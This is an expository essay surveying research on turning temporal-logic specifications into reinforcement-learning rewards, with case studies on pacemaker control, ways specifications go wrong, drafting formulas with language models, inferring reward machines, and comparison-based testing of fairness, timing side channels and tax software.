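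The learning method uses two copies of the product. In the first copy the agent collects its ordinary rewards, and at each step it moves to the second copy with probability 1 − λ. The probability that it is still in the first copy after t steps is λ^t, which has the same effect as discounting. In the second copy there are no ordinary rewards, only the target state of the ζ construction, and reaching it pays f. For ζ close enough to 1, the best expected total is then approximately

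(best discounted reward among the policies that satisfy the requirement with the highest probability) + f × (that probability).

If f is large enough, no amount of ordinary reward can make up for a lower probability of satisfying the requirement. How large f must be again depends on the unknown MDP. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and λ = 0.99, the discounted rewards of two policies can differ by up to 100. If every policy that doesn't maximize this probability is at least 0.1 below the maximum, an f just over 1,000 is enough.

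Hahn and colleagues tried this on the office patrol described earlier, where an ordinary reward machine leads the robot to risk repairing the dangling wire. They marked the completion of a round as accepting and left the rewards unchanged. Q-learning found the route that avoids the wire after 350,000 episodes, which took 165 seconds. The product had 876 states, small enough for a linear program with full knowledge of the model to confirm the result. The paper's nine test cases have between 6 and 1,254 states. One of the two smallest needed f = 500, so a small model doesn't guarantee a small f.

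The same group had already studied lexicographic orders of yes-or-no objectives in 2021. The agent maximises the probability of the first objective, then that of the second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. A designer might put "never enter the trap" first and "reach the goal and stay there" second. In the robot example, the robot takes the long way and satisfies both when the corridor is open. When the corridor is closed, it waits at the start forever, because only waiting is certain to avoid the trap. It would still wait if the chance of falling in were one in a million. This behaviour was described in the first section as a drawback of very large penalties, and a strict safety-first order produces it by design. The original formula, which joins both halves with "and", would send the robot out.

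Kazemi and colleagues combine a requirement with an average reward in their 2026 paper. In a simple case with two states, the first gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays there, and the second gives no reward but must be visited infinitely often. An agent that stays in the first state for k steps between visits to the second averages k/(k + 2), so a finite-memory policy that meets the requirement always averages less than 1. A policy that makes each stay longer than the last achieves a long-run average of 1 and still visits the second state infinitely often.

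To learn a nearly optimal policy, the program interrupts the agent with a small probability β at each step. After an interruption, the agent receives an extra penalty at each step until it takes an accepting transition. In seven case studies, the learned policies satisfied the requirement with probability 1. Their average reward was within 0.004 of the best possible in six cases and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

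### An opponent

An automaton that is good for MDPs may not be sufficient when the environment includes an opponent. Suppose the robot must eventually reach the goal and stay there forever, and an opponent can push it out once, at any time. After that the robot returns and nothing can move it again. The robot meets this objective whatever the opponent does, but the opponent can still prevent the automaton from the first section from accepting. If the robot moves the automaton to the committed state before the push, the opponent can push the robot out, and the automaton rejects the run. If the robot keeps the automaton in the waiting state until the push, the opponent can choose never to push, and the run never takes an accepting transition.

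A random push causes no such trouble. If it has a fixed chance of happening at every step, it eventually happens with probability 1, and the robot can commit afterwards. An opponent, unlike chance, can react to the robot's choice. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) explains that for two-player games the automaton has to meet a stricter condition called good for games. Its choices must be safe against every possible continuation.

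Deterministic automata meet this condition because their runs involve no choices, but deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular objective. The group's work on games therefore uses parity automata, whose transitions are numbered and which accept a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is odd. In 2020 the group proved that the value of a stochastic parity game is the limit of the values of simpler games, in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. Minimax Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that assumes the opponent replies optimally, can then approximate the value without being given the transition probabilities.

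An opponent can also be useful inside the automaton. Some specifications are lists of conditions of the form "if requests keep coming forever, grants must too", and translating such a list into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can require exponentially many states. Hahn and colleagues instead build an alternating automaton, which gives some of its choices to an imaginary opponent. Its size grows in proportion to the deterministic automaton's states times the number of conditions. Turning the learned policy into a controller still takes extra memory, but the learner does not have to handle it during training.

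### Promises about the future

The product MDP already lets rewards depend on the past. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, also let rewards and transitions depend on the future. When the agent takes certain actions, it promises that the rest of the run will have some omega-regular property, and it may receive a reward immediately. If it breaks a promise, it gets the worst possible payoff, whatever it has earned. Only policies that keep every promise with probability 1 are valid.

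The example is a robot that works in a clean laboratory and a dirty one. When it passes through the dirty area, it promises not to enter the clean laboratory until it has been decontaminated at one of two stations, which charge different fees. It also promises to keep visiting both laboratories forever. The robot could still postpone its visits to avoid the fees, like the agent that puts off writing b's, so the designers added a reward for each trip from the clean laboratory to the dirty one. The method turns all the promises into one good-for-MDPs automaton and then learns as with an omega-regular reward machine, which took 20 minutes in this example.

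The automaton is the hardest part to compute. Finding a nearly optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula. Typical formulas are much easier, and the program handled 99.47% of 10,000 random ones within ten minutes each. Simplification reduced the automata from an average of 48,367 states to 7, and the largest from 25 million to 60.

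### Continuous time

In a continuous-time MDP, the agent spends a random amount of time in each state, so time spent in good states is a natural measure of success alongside the number of visits to them. *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2023) distinguishes the probability of continuing to visit good states forever from the expected share of time spent in them.

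In their example, a vehicle on Mars can alternate between a safe base and a zone worth exploring, or take a route that usually leads straight to another such zone but sometimes ends in a crevasse. Suppose the vehicle spends half its time at the base when it alternates, and the risky route ends in the crevasse one time in ten but otherwise lets it explore forever. The safe policy then succeeds with probability 1 and explores half the time, while the risky one succeeds with probability 0.9 and explores 90% of the time on average. Mission planners would want the safe policy for a single rover, but with a fleet of drones they might accept some losses and choose the risky one. Maximizing the probability of success and maximizing the average time spent exploring need different rewards, and Falah and colleagues give a translation for each. The first section treated this preference for a risky policy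 as an error in the reward, but here the designer can ask for it deliberately.

### Environments that are not finite and flat

A recursive MDP is made up of component MDPs that can call one another or themselves, like procedures in a program. The stack of unfinished calls can grow without limit, so the whole system has infinitely many states. Etessami and Yannakakis had shown that if a component can have several exits, basic questions about the best policy are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them in all cases. If each component has a single exit, the caller always resumes from the same place, and one number can summarise the value of a call. In 2022 the group proved that a version of Q-learning converges for this single-exit case. The agent maximises a total reward, so the result extends the range of environments but not the translation from logic.

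A branching MDP describes a population, for example of cells, in which each member can produce more members of various types. The controller chooses an action for each member and incurs a cost that depends on what happens. There are infinitely many possible populations, but a population's expected cost is the sum of its members' expected costs, so the learner needs only one value for each combination of type and action. The group used this fact in 2021 to show that Q-learning can find an optimal policy in the limit.

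In regular reinforcement learning, Dohmen and colleagues' framework, each state is a regular language, meaning a possibly infinite set of strings that a finite automaton describes. An action transforms the whole set. With discounting, a learner can approximate the best value to any accuracy by looking a finite number of steps ahead. For larger problems, Dohmen and colleagues use a graph neural network that takes the automaton as input.

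Temperatures and speeds vary continuously, so no table can list all their values. In 2020 Lavaei, Somenzi, Soudjani, Trivedi and Zamani divided such a state space into finitely many cells and treated each cell as a state of a finite MDP. They had a standard algorithm learn from samples of the continuous system, without computing the MDP's transition probabilities. Their bound on the resulting error shrinks as the cells get smaller and grows with the number of steps, so the guarantee covers only objectives that the agent must achieve within a fixed time. The largest of their three tests was a seven-dimensional model of a BMW 320i. With seven dimensions, halving the width of the cells in every dimension multiplies their number by 2^7 = 128, which limits how tight the bound can be in practice.

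## What if the specification is wrong or missing?

All of these methods start from a formula or automaton that someone has already written. A designer turns an intention into a formula, a program turns the formula into a reward, and a learning algorithm turns the reward into a policy. The faithfulness theorems cover only the second step, and they hold whether or not the formula expresses what the designer wanted. The third step has convergence results but no general limit on how long learning takes. Formal specifications therefore prevent reward misspecification only if people find the right formula easier to write than the right reward.

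### Learning to pace a heart

Pacemakers are the best case for the argument because the industry has already written precise requirements for them. On the homepage, Trivedi describes two studies as designing pacemakers from "formal safety requirements rather than hand-crafted rewards", which fits the first study better than the second.

Both use duration calculus, a logic that can measure how long a condition lasts and count how often an event occurs in a given period. In the first, from 2021, Dole, Gupta and colleagues, in *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, specified a simple pacemaker that senses and paces only the ventricle, the heart's pumping chamber. It has four requirements:

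- Two paces must be at least a fixed interval apart.
- If no valid natural beat follows a pace, the next pace must come at the end of the interval.
- After a valid natural beat, the pacemaker must also pace at the end of the interval, unless another valid beat comes first.
- After starting up, the pacemaker must watch the heart for one interval before it paces.

A beat that comes during the refractory period, before the muscle has recovered from the previous one, doesn't count as valid.

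The simulated heart beats at a random moment in each cycle and starts a new cycle whenever the pacemaker paces it. The learner was not given the interval or the refractory period and had to learn both from a reward that a program derived from the requirements. A model checker given a full model of the heart found that a perfect policy existed in all five test cases.

| Refractory period | Pacing interval | Product states | Training episodes | Learned success probability |
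|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 120 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 270 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10 | 884 | 250,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 14 | 2,882 | 5,000,000 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 16 | 4,360 | 10,000,000 | 0.00 |

The last case had the same requirements as the others, so the failure came from the learning step. Dole and colleagues say that engineers must still verify and validate whatever the algorithm learns.

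The second study, *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements*, deals with a pacemaker that senses and paces two chambers. Dole, Gupta and colleagues (2023) translated a specification that the manufacturer Boston Scientific published in ordinary English. Their patient has a heart block in which every third ventricular beat is missing. A standard pacemaker supplies the missing beat, but always at a fixed time, and patients can feel the difference from their own rhythm.

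Dole and colleagues relaxed the requirement that fixes the pacing time. They turned the requirements into a shield, a component that blocks any action that would violate them, and let the agent learn when to pace within those limits. The simulated heart sped up or slowed down at random. Over 5,000 time points, the standard pacemaker always paced at 15 time units, while the learned one usually paced two units after the missing beat was due. The agent also often tried to pace immediately after an atrial beat, which the requirements forbid, and the shield stopped it each time.

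The designers, however, wrote the reward for matching the heart's rhythm by hand, separately from the specification. It includes the two-unit delay that keeps the pacemaker from pacing over a natural beat. This reward made the agent useful, while the formal requirements kept it safe. The study also shows that a careful industrial specification can leave out something patients care about, since a standard pacemaker can meet the safety requirements and still pace at a moment that feels wrong.

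### How formulas go wrong

John Komp, a co-author of both studies, warns in a doctoral thesis, *From Text to Life*, that errors in defining the learning objective can lead to flawed training and incorrect operation. Such errors are easy to make in logic too. The 2021 paper introduces duration calculus with the requirement that the heart should beat 60 to 100 times in every minute:

□[(ℓ = 60) → (60 ≤ Σhb ≤ 100)]

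Here □ means "in every interval", ℓ is the interval's length in seconds and Σhb is the number of heartbeats in it. Suppose a heart beats 60 times in 20 seconds, stops for 40 seconds, and repeats this forever. Any 60-second interval contains 60 or 61 beats, so the formula is true, although the patient would be in grave danger. A learner that had only this formula could therefore learn to allow such pauses. The formula is only an illustration, and the actual pacemaker requirements rule them out.

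A formula also depends on labels, which determine the states where a word like "trap" is true. In the robot example from the first section, the short route leads into the trap one time in ten. If a faulty sensor never reports the trap, both routes satisfy "reach the goal and stay there, and never enter the trap" with probability 1 according to the labels, so the learner may take the short one. The theorems still hold because they are about labelled runs.

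People also misread formulas. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a grid game of capture the flag with rules for one team's movements. The rules were specified in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with explicit time limits. In each of 30 cases, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey them. On average they were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Whether they saw a formula, an English version or a decision tree made no significant difference.

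The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants also tended to approve rules that allowed the team to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake when checking a safety requirement. The task was new to everyone, and experts don't usually do this kind of check by hand, as Siu and colleagues note. The researchers also looked at 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

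In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), some of the 55 participants drew example routes before answering. They had to draw three winning routes before approving the rules, or one losing route before rejecting them. Average accuracy was 65%, but with only two possible answers this time, guessing would give 50%. Drawing routes made no significant difference, even when a program told participants whether their routes obeyed the rules.

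These experiments tested how well people read formulas, but a designer has to write them. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied both skills among students and researchers. Siu and colleagues report that its participants translated LTL into English fairly well but made many mistakes translating English into LTL, such as leaving out "eventually" or "always". The three studies are good evidence that formulas are difficult, but none asked people to write or check a numerical reward for the same task, so they don't show whether rewards are any easier.

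Some goals have no agreed formula. Fairness can mean that different groups get similar outcomes, or that two people who differ only in sex or race get the same outcome. A lender that sets a lower standard for one group to equalise approval rates meets the first definition but violates the second. Logic can express either definition exactly, but someone still has to choose which one to use.

### Checking, refining and drafting formulas

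A designer can test a formula on single scenarios before any learning starts, which is a clear advantage over a reward. Dole and colleagues did this with the Boston Scientific requirements. In one difficult scenario, a ventricular beat comes too early to count and an atrial beat soon follows, so pacing on schedule would exceed the maximum heart rate. The automata ignored the first beat and delayed pacing until the limit allowed it, as the designers intended. A hand-written reward gives such a run a total without showing whether the behavior was correct, so it is harder to tell from one run whether the reward is right.

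Software can also refine a specification that is too coarse to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, give the example of an agent that has to cross nine rooms by way of a halfway region. The region happens to include a spot from which the agent can't escape. Their program, AutoSpec, splits the task into stages and finds the ones where the learned policy succeeds too rarely. It then tries up to four changes to such a stage, in this order:

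1. Shrink the target region to the part that the agent has reached, and remove areas where it got into trouble from the safe region.
2. Add a waypoint.
3. Remove starting points from which the agent failed.
4. Add an alternative route.

In the nine rooms, AutoSpec cuts the inescapable spot out of the halfway region, and the agent's success probability rises. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. This protects the designer's original requirement but limits what AutoSpec can repair. If the original requires the wrong thing, every refinement does too. If the original leaves out a hazard, AutoSpec would add it only if the hazard also interferes with the stated goal.

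Language models can draft formulas, but they tend to make errors that people overlook. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports only 2 syntax errors among unsuccessful translations. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement, and in 23 cases the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Siu and colleagues' participants were worst at spotting rules that allowed too much, so a reviewer may well approve such a formula.

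A specification can be wrong because a language model misread a small word in the requirement. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, treated "unless" as a simple negation where the requirement meant "until a condition occurs". *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that small models wrote more accurate formulas when software restricted them to valid syntax and gave them relevant examples.

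Another approach doesn't require the user to read formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program keeps a list of candidate formulas, sometimes millions of them, and shows the user a run on which some of them disagree. The user says whether that run is acceptable, and the program discards every formula that gives the other answer. If each answer removed half the candidates, 20 answers would narrow a million formulas to about one. The user can also give hints in plain words, such as "Deliver the object after a pickup". This hint becomes G(pickup → F deliver), and the program searches first among the formulas consistent with it. Judging one run is probably easier than judging all the runs that a formula allows. But the method relies on correct answers, and it can't find a formula that isn't on its list.

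Trivedi's own work with language models adds logical checking. A 2025 project mentioned on the homepage uses SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true, to ground a model's output in logical reasoning. The research group also wants models to explain formal specifications in ordinary language and to check one another's output for consistency. A solver can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but it can't determine whether the premises match what the user meant.

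This evidence supports a narrower argument against hand-written rewards than the one Trivedi usually makes. Designers who write a formula don't have to balance rewards against penalties, which caused the error in the robot and office examples, and they can test the formula before training. They can still leave something out, attach the wrong labels or misread what they have written. The method suits pacemakers well because engineers have refined the requirements over many years. It is less useful where nobody has a specification, a problem Trivedi has worked on separately.

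### Inferring a reward machine by queries

Sometimes an environment gives rewards according to a rule that nobody has written down. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021), which Trivedi co-wrote, uses the example of a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The coffee machine makes weak coffee 10% of the time, and the office rejects it, so the same behaviour sometimes earns a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. An ordinary reward machine can't represent this, but a probabilistic one can, because it chooses its next state at random.

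The method adapts L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether particular sequences belong to the target language and whether its current guess is correct. Here the only teacher is the environment, so the program has to get its answers indirectly.

1. To ask about a sequence such as "coffee, then office", it pays the agent a temporary reward for making those events happen in that order. Meanwhile it records the real rewards, and it repeats this until it can estimate how often each one occurs.
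2. It treats two histories as the same state of the machine if a statistical test finds no difference in the rewards that follow them.
3. It builds a machine from these states and has the agent learn with it. If the agent comes across a new sequence, or a familiar one with different rewards, the program goes back to asking questions.

The statistical test is conservative. With 20,000 samples in total, the program needs roughly 6,100 observations of each of two histories to distinguish a reward that comes 90% of the time from one that always comes.

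Velasquez and colleagues also describe a simpler version that uses only runs of a finished policy. From 10,000 runs of the best coffee policy, it rebuilt a reward machine in which a delivery sometimes earns nothing. An operator who saw this might check the coffee machine. The rebuilt reward machine omits decorations because the policy never steps on one.

An inferred machine describes the reward the environment gives, which may differ from the one the designer wanted. If the reward is misspecified, the machine will contain the same mistake, but in a form that a person can inspect.

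### Testing software by comparison

Much ordinary software has neither a reward to observe nor a list of correct outputs. Trivedi and Saeid Tizpaz-Niari, a former doctoral student, have tested such software by running it on two inputs that differ in a known way and comparing the results. An omega-regular objective can't express a requirement about how two runs compare, because it accepts or rejects one run at a time, and each run may look fine on its own.

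*Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence* lists Tizpaz-Niari's 2020 thesis on performance debugging and side channels. A timing side channel leaks a secret through the time a program takes. To find one, a tester keeps the public input fixed, changes the secret and compares the running times. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password and stops at the first wrong letter. There are about 209 billion possible passwords, but an attacker who can time the program precisely needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, because each correct letter makes the check take slightly longer.

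To check fairness, the tester changes only protected attributes, such as sex, race or age, and sees whether the decision changes. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) automates this in a tool called DICE, which also measures how serious each case is. Suppose there are 16 combinations of sex, race and age group. If a neural network gives a person the same result for all 16, it uses 0 bits of protected information. If it gives 16 different results, it uses all 4 bits, and if it gives four results for four combinations each, it uses 2. DICE also uses this number to guide its search towards people for whom the network uses more protected information.

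DICE found about 79,000 discriminatory cases in 15 minutes in a network trained on census data, with sex as the protected attribute. Three earlier tools found between 10,400 and 21,600. DICE also switches neurons on or off to find the ones responsible for the discrimination. Switching the neurons it identified in the census network reduced the measured discrimination by 20% and accuracy by 3%.

Monjezi and colleagues point out that a network can use postcode as a proxy for race even when race is not an input. A network that discriminates only by postcode would pass the test, because changing only the race would not change its decision.

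Trivedi has since co-written *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025), which draws on the statistics of rare, extreme events. He also co-wrote *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, which proposes a causal framework for evaluating such practices.

Tax software is hard to test because working out the right answer for even one taxpayer takes legal and accounting expertise. But US law follows precedent, so similar cases should have similar outcomes. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022), Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues worked with tax experts to turn this idea into 16 rules for the 2020 tax year. One kind of rule compares two taxpayers. For example, if they differ only in age, the older one's refund must be at least as large as the younger one's.

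They tested OpenTaxSolver, a free program, on thousands of random taxpayers. For 2020, married couples filing jointly could claim a credit for low earners only if their income was at most $56,844. The 2020 version failed every one of more than 18,000 tests of this rule because it did not check the income limit properly. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed. US courts hold taxpayers responsible for errors in their returns even if the software caused them.

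Comparison has limits here too, since a program that made every refund $100 too small would still pass the age test. The rules also have to change with the law. For instance, married people who filed separately could claim the credit in 2021 but not in 2020. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues adapted their rules to other years with little effort, but the software also needs updating every year. A student in Trivedi's group has studied the technical challenges of using language models to make those updates.
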